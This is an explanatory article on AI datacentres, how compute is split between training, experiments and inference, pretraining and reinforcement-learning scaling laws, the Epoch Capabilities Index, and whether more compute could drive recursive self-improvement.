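# Why AI developers build large datacentres, and whether more computing power can drive AI self-improvement

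## What an AI datacentre does and what self-improvement means

An AI datacentre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers for training and running AI systems. The largest serve frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 AI datacentres using satellite images and building permits. Together, their computing hardware can draw 15.7 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of this capacity at about $38 billion per gigawatt, which implies a total of roughly $600 billion for the 99 sites.

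The money buys computing power, or compute. More compute makes models more capable and lets a developer serve more customers. AI systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors, so more compute may also speed up AI development, and perhaps lead to development that keeps speeding itself up. Writers usually call that last possibility recursive self-improvement. The idea is sixty years old, and people use the term to mean several different things.

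### Chips, racks and megawatts

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. To produce an answer, a computer combines the weights with the user's input, almost entirely by multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

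AI chips specialise in multiplying matrices. Google's version is the TPU. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a core for multiplying matrices with a stack of fast memory attached. The chip copies weights from the memory to the core one block at a time, fetching the next block while the core multiplies the current one, and writes the results back to the memory. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) do the same job with a different internal layout.

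A chip's speed is often limited by how fast it can read from memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. The textbook gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights of two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes in all, which is far more than one chip of the type used can hold. If the model is split across 32 chips, each holds 12.5 gigabytes and needs about ten milliseconds to read its share from memory. The chips must read every weight again for each fragment of text the model produces, so on this hardware each fragment takes at least that long, however fast the chips multiply. Large models therefore need many chips side by side, with very fast links between them.

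This is why the chips sit in racks, cabinets that hold them as close together as their heat allows. NVIDIA's current rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. A rack of the previous generation is a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is enough power for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary datacentre uses. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt site would hold 40,000 of its newest GPUs. That is about 555 racks, with 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its supporting equipment.

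People in the industry measure a datacentre's size in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts), partly because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, whoever made them. Outsiders can also estimate a site's power. Epoch AI counts the fans and chillers in satellite pictures, works out how much heat they can remove, and infers the power of the hardware inside. It reckons its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The usual figure is IT power, the capacity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add a fifth to a half.

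The largest AI datacentre in Epoch AI's live database is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI and has a capacity of 1,246 megawatts. In the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, it had about 946 megawatts and ranked just behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Datacentres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so Colossus 2 probably uses about as much electricity as the city, or somewhat more.

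Megawatts are only a rough guide to compute, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. Epoch AI therefore also measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA's older H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the New Carlisle site, which runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and uses 824 megawatts, which is about a quarter more compute with a fifth less power.

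### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute in three ways. The first is training compute, which goes into the runs that produce a released model. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts the training of a recent frontier model at around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. All of Colossus 2, running at its rated peak speed, would perform that many in about ten hours. Real runs take much longer, because chips run well below their rated speed and developers seldom use a whole site for one run. Even so, a single final run does not explain why a developer wants so much hardware all year.

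Much of the rest goes to experiments. Before the final run, researchers test ideas on trial models, most of which nobody outside the company sees. Ostrovsky, citing Epoch AI's research, reports that the experimental compute used for these trials, including failed ones, is many times the compute used for final runs.

Inference compute runs a finished model. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations, so one training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Developers use inference to serve customers, but also to write code, set up experiments and read the results in their own work. This internal use matters a good deal for self-improvement because it lets developers use chips to do research work.

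The same chip can serve all three uses because the multiplications are the same, and an operator needs only to load different software and weights. SpaceX stated in its 2026 stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there and at its sister site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool maker Cursor as the site's users.

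A developer can also shift chips between uses at short notice. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator so popular that the company ran out of compute to serve it and took chips away from research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this decision "sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

Some chips are harder to switch between inference and training. Google designed its TPU v5e for inference, and the chip's fast links connect at most 256 chips, compared with 8,960 for the v5p. An operator could still train on the v5e, but a very large training run would have to send much of its traffic over a slower network.

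### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods let a developer get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model of a certain quality takes 100 units of compute to train this year and only 25 next year because methods have improved, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the developer also doubles its training compute to 200 units, its effective compute grows eightfold, to the equivalent of 800 units used with this year's methods.

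*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in what it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. No single figure holds for every task and model size, because predicting text is only part of what users want from a model, and some improvements save a larger share of compute on large models than on small ones. Effective compute is useful here because it measures the gains from a new datacentre and a new idea in the same units. If AI systems can supply the ideas, a developer's models might keep improving even in a year when it installs no new chips.

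### The history of recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

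Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, extended the argument in works of 2001 and 2008. He popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, though Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear. Yudkowsky began with a "seed AI", a system able to produce an improved version of itself, which produces another in turn. A seed AI can be less capable than the machine Good began with, which was already far beyond any human, but the argument then depends more on what happens between one version and the next.

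People use the term "self-improvement" in different ways. Favaro and Clark, in a 2026 definition reported by Cunningham and colleagues, reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology since the first tools. Salvaggio, a sceptic, asks what the "self" refers to. In practice, a developer's staff and AI agents train a successor, and the process needs an automatic signal to replace human judgement, such as a test that code either passes or fails. Good signals exist for only some parts of the work.

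### Four claims that people often confuse

Cunningham and colleagues set the disputed term aside and define four narrower ones.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies have one, and AI has had several for a long time. Even a real loop can fade. Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and is growing at 100 per cent a year, while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Later growth then depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by one per cent. The values in the table follow from that definition.

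| Level of efficiency | Growth per year, elasticity 0.5 | Growth per year, elasticity 1 | Growth per year, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| 16 | 25% | 100% | 400% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, improvements come twice as fast once efficiency has quadrupled. But they add to a base four times as large, so the growth rate halves. Every column contains a feedback loop, but only the loop in the last column speeds up. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below one.

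*R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company with such AI might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. If it replaced a thousand researchers with equally capable AI systems at the same cost, it would get the same amount of research as before. Progress would speed up only if the AI researchers became cheaper, better or more numerous, and these gains outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and any shortage of chips to test them on.

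*Self-sustaining acceleration*, the table's last column, means that AI systems can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. Automating all research does not guarantee this. Full automation is not strictly required either, because the definition holds the number of human researchers constant, but not necessarily at zero. Good skips the step from automation to acceleration when he writes "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine can do the work, but his argument also needs each round of improvement to come faster than the one before.

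An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, means that AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. If the elasticity in the last column stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after two years, which is a good reason to doubt that the elasticity would stay at that level. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already reaches half of its maximum possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. An acceleration may therefore be temporary, though it could still matter a great deal to people at the time.

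### Three loops

The answer to Salvaggio's question about the "self" differs for each loop by which AI might speed up its own development, because each successive loop includes more of the world outside the model.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, and the better algorithms produce AI that improves them further, using the same stock of chips. This loop could be the fastest because it doesn't require manufacturing or construction.

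In the hardware loop, AI helps design better chips or make more of them, and the added compute yields better AI. Each cycle takes at least as long as manufacturing and installing the chips.

In the revenue loop, better AI earns or attracts more money, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. OpenAI describes its own growth as a "flywheel" of this kind in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside individual companies.

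## How more compute makes models more capable

All three loops rely on more effective compute producing a more capable model. Researchers first measured this link in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024 developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, and on longer reasoning when the finished model runs. The evidence on this link is much better for pretraining than for the two newer uses.

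### Pretraining

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make the right token more probable. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters that reads D tokens needs about

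C ≈ 6ND

operations of training compute. A fuller count by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, comes within about 4 per cent of this rule for models of a billion parameters or more.

The usual measure of success in pretraining is the loss. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with the formula

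L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, which gives a loss of 1.94. A developer with a hundred times the compute could make both the model and the dataset ten times larger. The table shows the resulting loss, calculated with the original constants and with a later correction of them.

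| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the original constants, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the model's loss and E. The loss keeps falling, but if one such increase lowers it by 0.12, the next lowers it by only 0.06 and takes a hundred times as much compute.

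These results changed how developers used their compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised that developers with ten times more compute should use most of it to make the model larger, training a model 5.5 times the size on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice partly to the training schedule, which Kaplan's group had not adjusted to the length of each run, making short runs look worse than they needed to be. They advised increasing model size and data in equal proportion instead. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

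The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the losses off the colours of the dots, and their fit differed clearly from the original. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a member of Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding in the published constants added to the error. The faulty formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, in line with the team's two other methods. It also raises the floor on the loss to 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement on this measure.

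The general form of the law has held up better than the first estimates of its constants. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the law is mainly useful because a researcher can fit the curve to many small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a very large one before paying for it. Few other technologies let a company predict a technical result so well before spending the money. The forecast doesn't show how much a given fall in loss is worth.

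### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the problems, such as those in mathematics and coding, have answers that a computer can check. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. In the experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each training step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, and a single attempt could run to 16,384 tokens.

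Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the returns scale. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b the steepness of the curve. If b is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91 per cent of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99 per cent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

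The ceiling depends on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other popular changes only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. Larger models also reached higher ceilings. Pretraining seems to matter for similar reasons. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss consistently do better after reinforcement learning, and that this link strengthens with longer reinforcement learning. A developer therefore cannot simply replace pretraining with reinforcement learning.

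It is harder to tell whether current training is close to a ceiling. Some developers report equal gains from each doubling of compute, which gives a straight line instead of an S-curve. Cheng and colleagues found that the two shapes fit the first 200 steps of their runs almost equally well. When they nearly doubled the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, but one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were also more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning. These models are small compared with frontier models, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

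Part of the rapid progress since 2024 came from increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning, which had started low. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1, its predecessor. A developer can make such increases cheaply only once or twice. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for the reinforcement learning of its R1-Zero model as for its pretraining. Ten times as much would still have been only 37.5 per cent of the pretraining compute, but a hundred times as much would have been nearly four times the pretraining compute.

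### Longer and parallel reasoning

A developer can also improve answers without changing the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token takes about two operations per parameter, so ten times as much reasoning uses at least ten times as much compute. The model can also make several attempts in parallel, and a program then chooses the most common answer or tests each one.

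The gains from parallel attempts can be large. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 3.8 per cent of problems in a puzzle task called BoxNet in one attempt and 34 per cent within 1,024 attempts. The model evidently had almost no chance on most of the problems, because 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them if each had had a 3.8 per cent chance of success. A problem counts towards the 34 per cent if any attempt succeeds, so a user would need a reliable way to recognise the right one. A user can do this for code by running it against a test, but there is no such test for a business plan.

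Reinforcement learning after pretraining overlaps with this method. In most of the comparisons by Cheng's team, especially in mathematics, it raised the model's score on a single attempt but lowered its score on 1,024 attempts, because it made the model more likely to use approaches that already worked and less likely to use rarer ones. BoxNet was an exception, with the score rising to 9.9 per cent on a single attempt and 51 per cent on 1,024. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore comes from models doing in one attempt what used to take many.

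### Trading training compute against inference compute

The simplest way to use more compute in training and less in running a model is to train a smaller model for longer. According to the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 3.6 trillion tokens can match the loss of one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. Training the smaller model takes about 30 per cent more compute, but running it takes half as much per token. The savings make up for the extra training compute after the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is not much for a popular service.

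Developers no longer follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, because it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of serving users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is far too many by the old rule.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared published results for OpenAI's reasoning models and concluded that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. If Ord is right, scaling up this kind of training will soon become impractical, and most further gains from reasoning models must come from longer and more expensive answers. Developers would then need datacentres for inference even if their training runs stopped growing.

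Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that Ord's ratio is based on limited data. The first point is compatible with Ord's argument, because the best answers available each year can still be expensive even if they become cheap a year later. The second is more damaging, because the exact ratio determines how soon the limit arrives.

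### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss measures only text prediction, and most individual tests are useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which is similar to comparing students who sat different exams. If enough students sit both of two exams, an examiner can work out which is harder and then rank students who sat only one.

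For every model and benchmark the method assumes that

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use training compute or release dates, so any relation between compute and the index comes from the scores themselves.

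The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line to the index and the natural logarithm of training compute. Its slope was about 6.5 points, which means the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Meta's Llama 2 models fit this closely. The versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger took about ten times the compute, and Epoch AI scores them at 98.4 and 113.6. In the later Llama 3.1 family, however, about 50 times more compute raised the score by only 13.6 points, or 8 for each tenfold increase. Ho and colleagues also found a much lower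 slope for this family and could not explain it.

Fifteen points per tenfold increase in compute is therefore a rough average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that compute figures are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, so outsiders cannot check the slope for frontier models. Like the loss formula, the straight line implies that equal gains require ever larger increases in compute. The next 15 points require ten times as much compute as the last 15, unless better methods make up part of the difference.

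Better methods have evidently contributed a lot. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. On the fitted slope, 14 points a year corresponds to an almost ninefold annual increase in training compute. Yet capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, according to a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. Epoch AI considers better data a likely explanation. Larger datacentres therefore account for only part of the index's rise.

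The index can also be used to estimate how much inference compute could replace extra training compute. Cunningham and colleagues infer from earlier estimates that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. With the slope of 6.5, this implies that a developer could replace a tenfold increase in training compute with between 9 and 90 times as much inference compute. The estimates behind this range come from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

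A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of identifying places from pictures. Google's showed the opposite pattern. Narrowly specialised models can score poorly even if they excel in their own field. The index omits speed and price, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can also train for particular tests, which inflates the scores.

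### Whether better scores mean useful work

A sceptic can accept all of these curves and still doubt that they matter, because nobody buys slightly better text prediction for its own sake, and benchmark questions are more clearly defined than most work.

Demand for models offers some evidence that benchmark scores reflect real capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with a measure of capability built from different benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the two have a correlation of 0.95, and demand for a model rises with its capability on either measure. The link with demand is better evidence than another benchmark because users have reason to avoid a model that fails at their work, but it is not conclusive because users also read benchmark results. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, tuning models to benchmarks exaggerates progress,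 but probably only modestly, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The distinction matters for self-improvement because algorithm work often has a clear score, so compute might raise narrow capability quickly while progress elsewhere remains slow. An index weighted towards mathematics and reasoning could then overstate how useful new models are to an ordinary business but still fairly reflect how useful they are in AI research.

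### The supply of data

The loss formula has a separate term for data, so compute alone is not enough. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, the best use of 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations, 175 times the compute of a recent frontier run, is to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion tokens of text. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* cites an estimate that the world's stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens and will be exhausted between 2026 and 2032. That single run would use nearly all of it, and developers who train smaller models on more text would reach the limit with less compute.

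The shortage need not stop progress suddenly. The formula assumes that a model is trained on each token once, but developers can repeat text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* notes that repetition improves a model, with smaller gains from each pass. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia more than three times. Developers can also filter out poor text or use one model to generate training text for another. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and needed 3 per cent of the training compute. Because DistilBERT relied on BERT, this shows how to copy a capability with less compute, not how to exceed it.

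Reinforcement learning depends less on the stock of text, because the model generates its own attempts at problems. Khatri and colleagues ran their main experiments on about 52,000 mathematics problems, which the models went through repeatedly. Developers still need good problems and reliable ways to score the attempts, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data of various kinds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design future training problems, which would ease the shortage of problems whose answers a computer can check. Good training data will probably remain scarce for longer for work that only an experienced person can judge, or whose results take months to appear.

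## How developers divide their compute between customers and research

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute between training, experiments and inference. Outsiders have estimated the split from leaked investor documents, stock-market filings and the records of a few open projects. These sources all suggest that the final training run for a released model takes only a small part of a developer's research compute. Outsiders know much less about the newest use of compute, running AI agents that work on the developer's own research.

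### What research compute pays for

The best-known estimate of how an AI developer divides its compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI published it in October 2025, using press reports of figures OpenAI had given investors. OpenAI put its training compute for the year at $3 billion and its inference compute at $1.8 billion. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, but its accounts spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the year's research spending $2 billion and the total for training and research $5 billion.

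Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over the following months. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it multiplied the number of H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rent of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The middle values give $400 million to $500 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion. If all three inputs for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their ranges, it alone would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

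The spending figures are less certain than they look, because the investor documents date from September 2024 and the figures for the last quarter are projections. The other nine tenths includes experiments, but also basic research, generating text for later training, and training models that OpenAI never released.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, although each company spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI.

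The filings make the totals more certain than OpenAI's, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of each run from the number of operations it used. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations on H800s, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, takes about 11 million chip-hours at a quarter of the chips' rated speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for speeds of 15 to 35 per cent of the rated maximum and rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run could cost between $12 million and $56 million.

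MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost $5 million or $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3 per cent. All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs take a larger share of the computation, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

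Open projects can count chip-hours directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) does so for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their weights, data and code. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, or 18 per cent of the total, and development took the other 6.85 million. Including the generation of training data, which the paper counts separately, would lower the final runs' share.

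A few large runs can account for most of a project's compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that 13 per cent of the runs in the whole development of Moshi, a speech model, used nearly 90 per cent of the compute. Failed runs were ten times as common as ablations (tests that change or remove one component to see what it contributes), but they used less compute each. The 13 per cent includes the final runs, so the figure does not describe experiments alone. Still, a developer with a similar distribution of runs would free up little compute by cutting its many small tests.

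If developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a follower that learns the answers from the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to use for training. Z.ai's share does not fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, are too little evidence to settle the question.

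### Research compared with serving customers

The table shows how much developers spend on research, including final runs, and how much on inference for customers.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
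| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their filings. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a press report of the company's projections from December 2025. The report gave training spending of $4.1 billion, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent. Epoch AI assumed that the training figure covered all research compute and that the other 60 per cent of revenue was the cost of inference, and it calls the result somewhat speculative. The row for OpenAI in 2025 combines a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion with a finding in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that research and inference used roughly equal amounts of compute.

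The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research fell between 2024 and 2025, but its research spending still rose by about $3 billion. Serving more customers did not reduce the research budget, at least over a whole year.

The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and paid for the chips itself in those years, so the table omits the compute used to serve Microsoft's customers. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips when its cloud partners sell access to Claude. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the missing compute could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own. Including that much would lower OpenAI's research share for 2025 to about 40 per cent.

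### The developers' share of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

Much of the uncertainty is about the world total. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but some had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share would be 14 per cent.

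In September 2026 Epoch AI published fuller estimates for all five developers, again for the end of 2025. The last column compares them with a world total of 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
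| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million. With the longer installation delay they would be 51 per cent of the total, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity year by year. It reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using NVIDIA's sales of each type and the power each type needs. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, gave 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure depends on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could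 each explain part of the gap. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of their business.

Part of the remaining compute goes to that other business. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute, but Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outside customers and also serves Google's own models to businesses. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI does not break down the rest of the world's compute, but says it probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and work on images, sound, biology and robotics.

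The leaders' share has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the supply of chips.

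### AI agents as a new use of research compute

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models in July 2026, reported that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 100-fold rise is hard to interpret because OpenAI published neither the starting share nor the final one. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which would leave nearly all research compute for other work, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would mean that agents were using half of it. The only certainty is that the share started at 1 per cent or less, because a 100-fold rise from anything higher would exceed 100 per cent.

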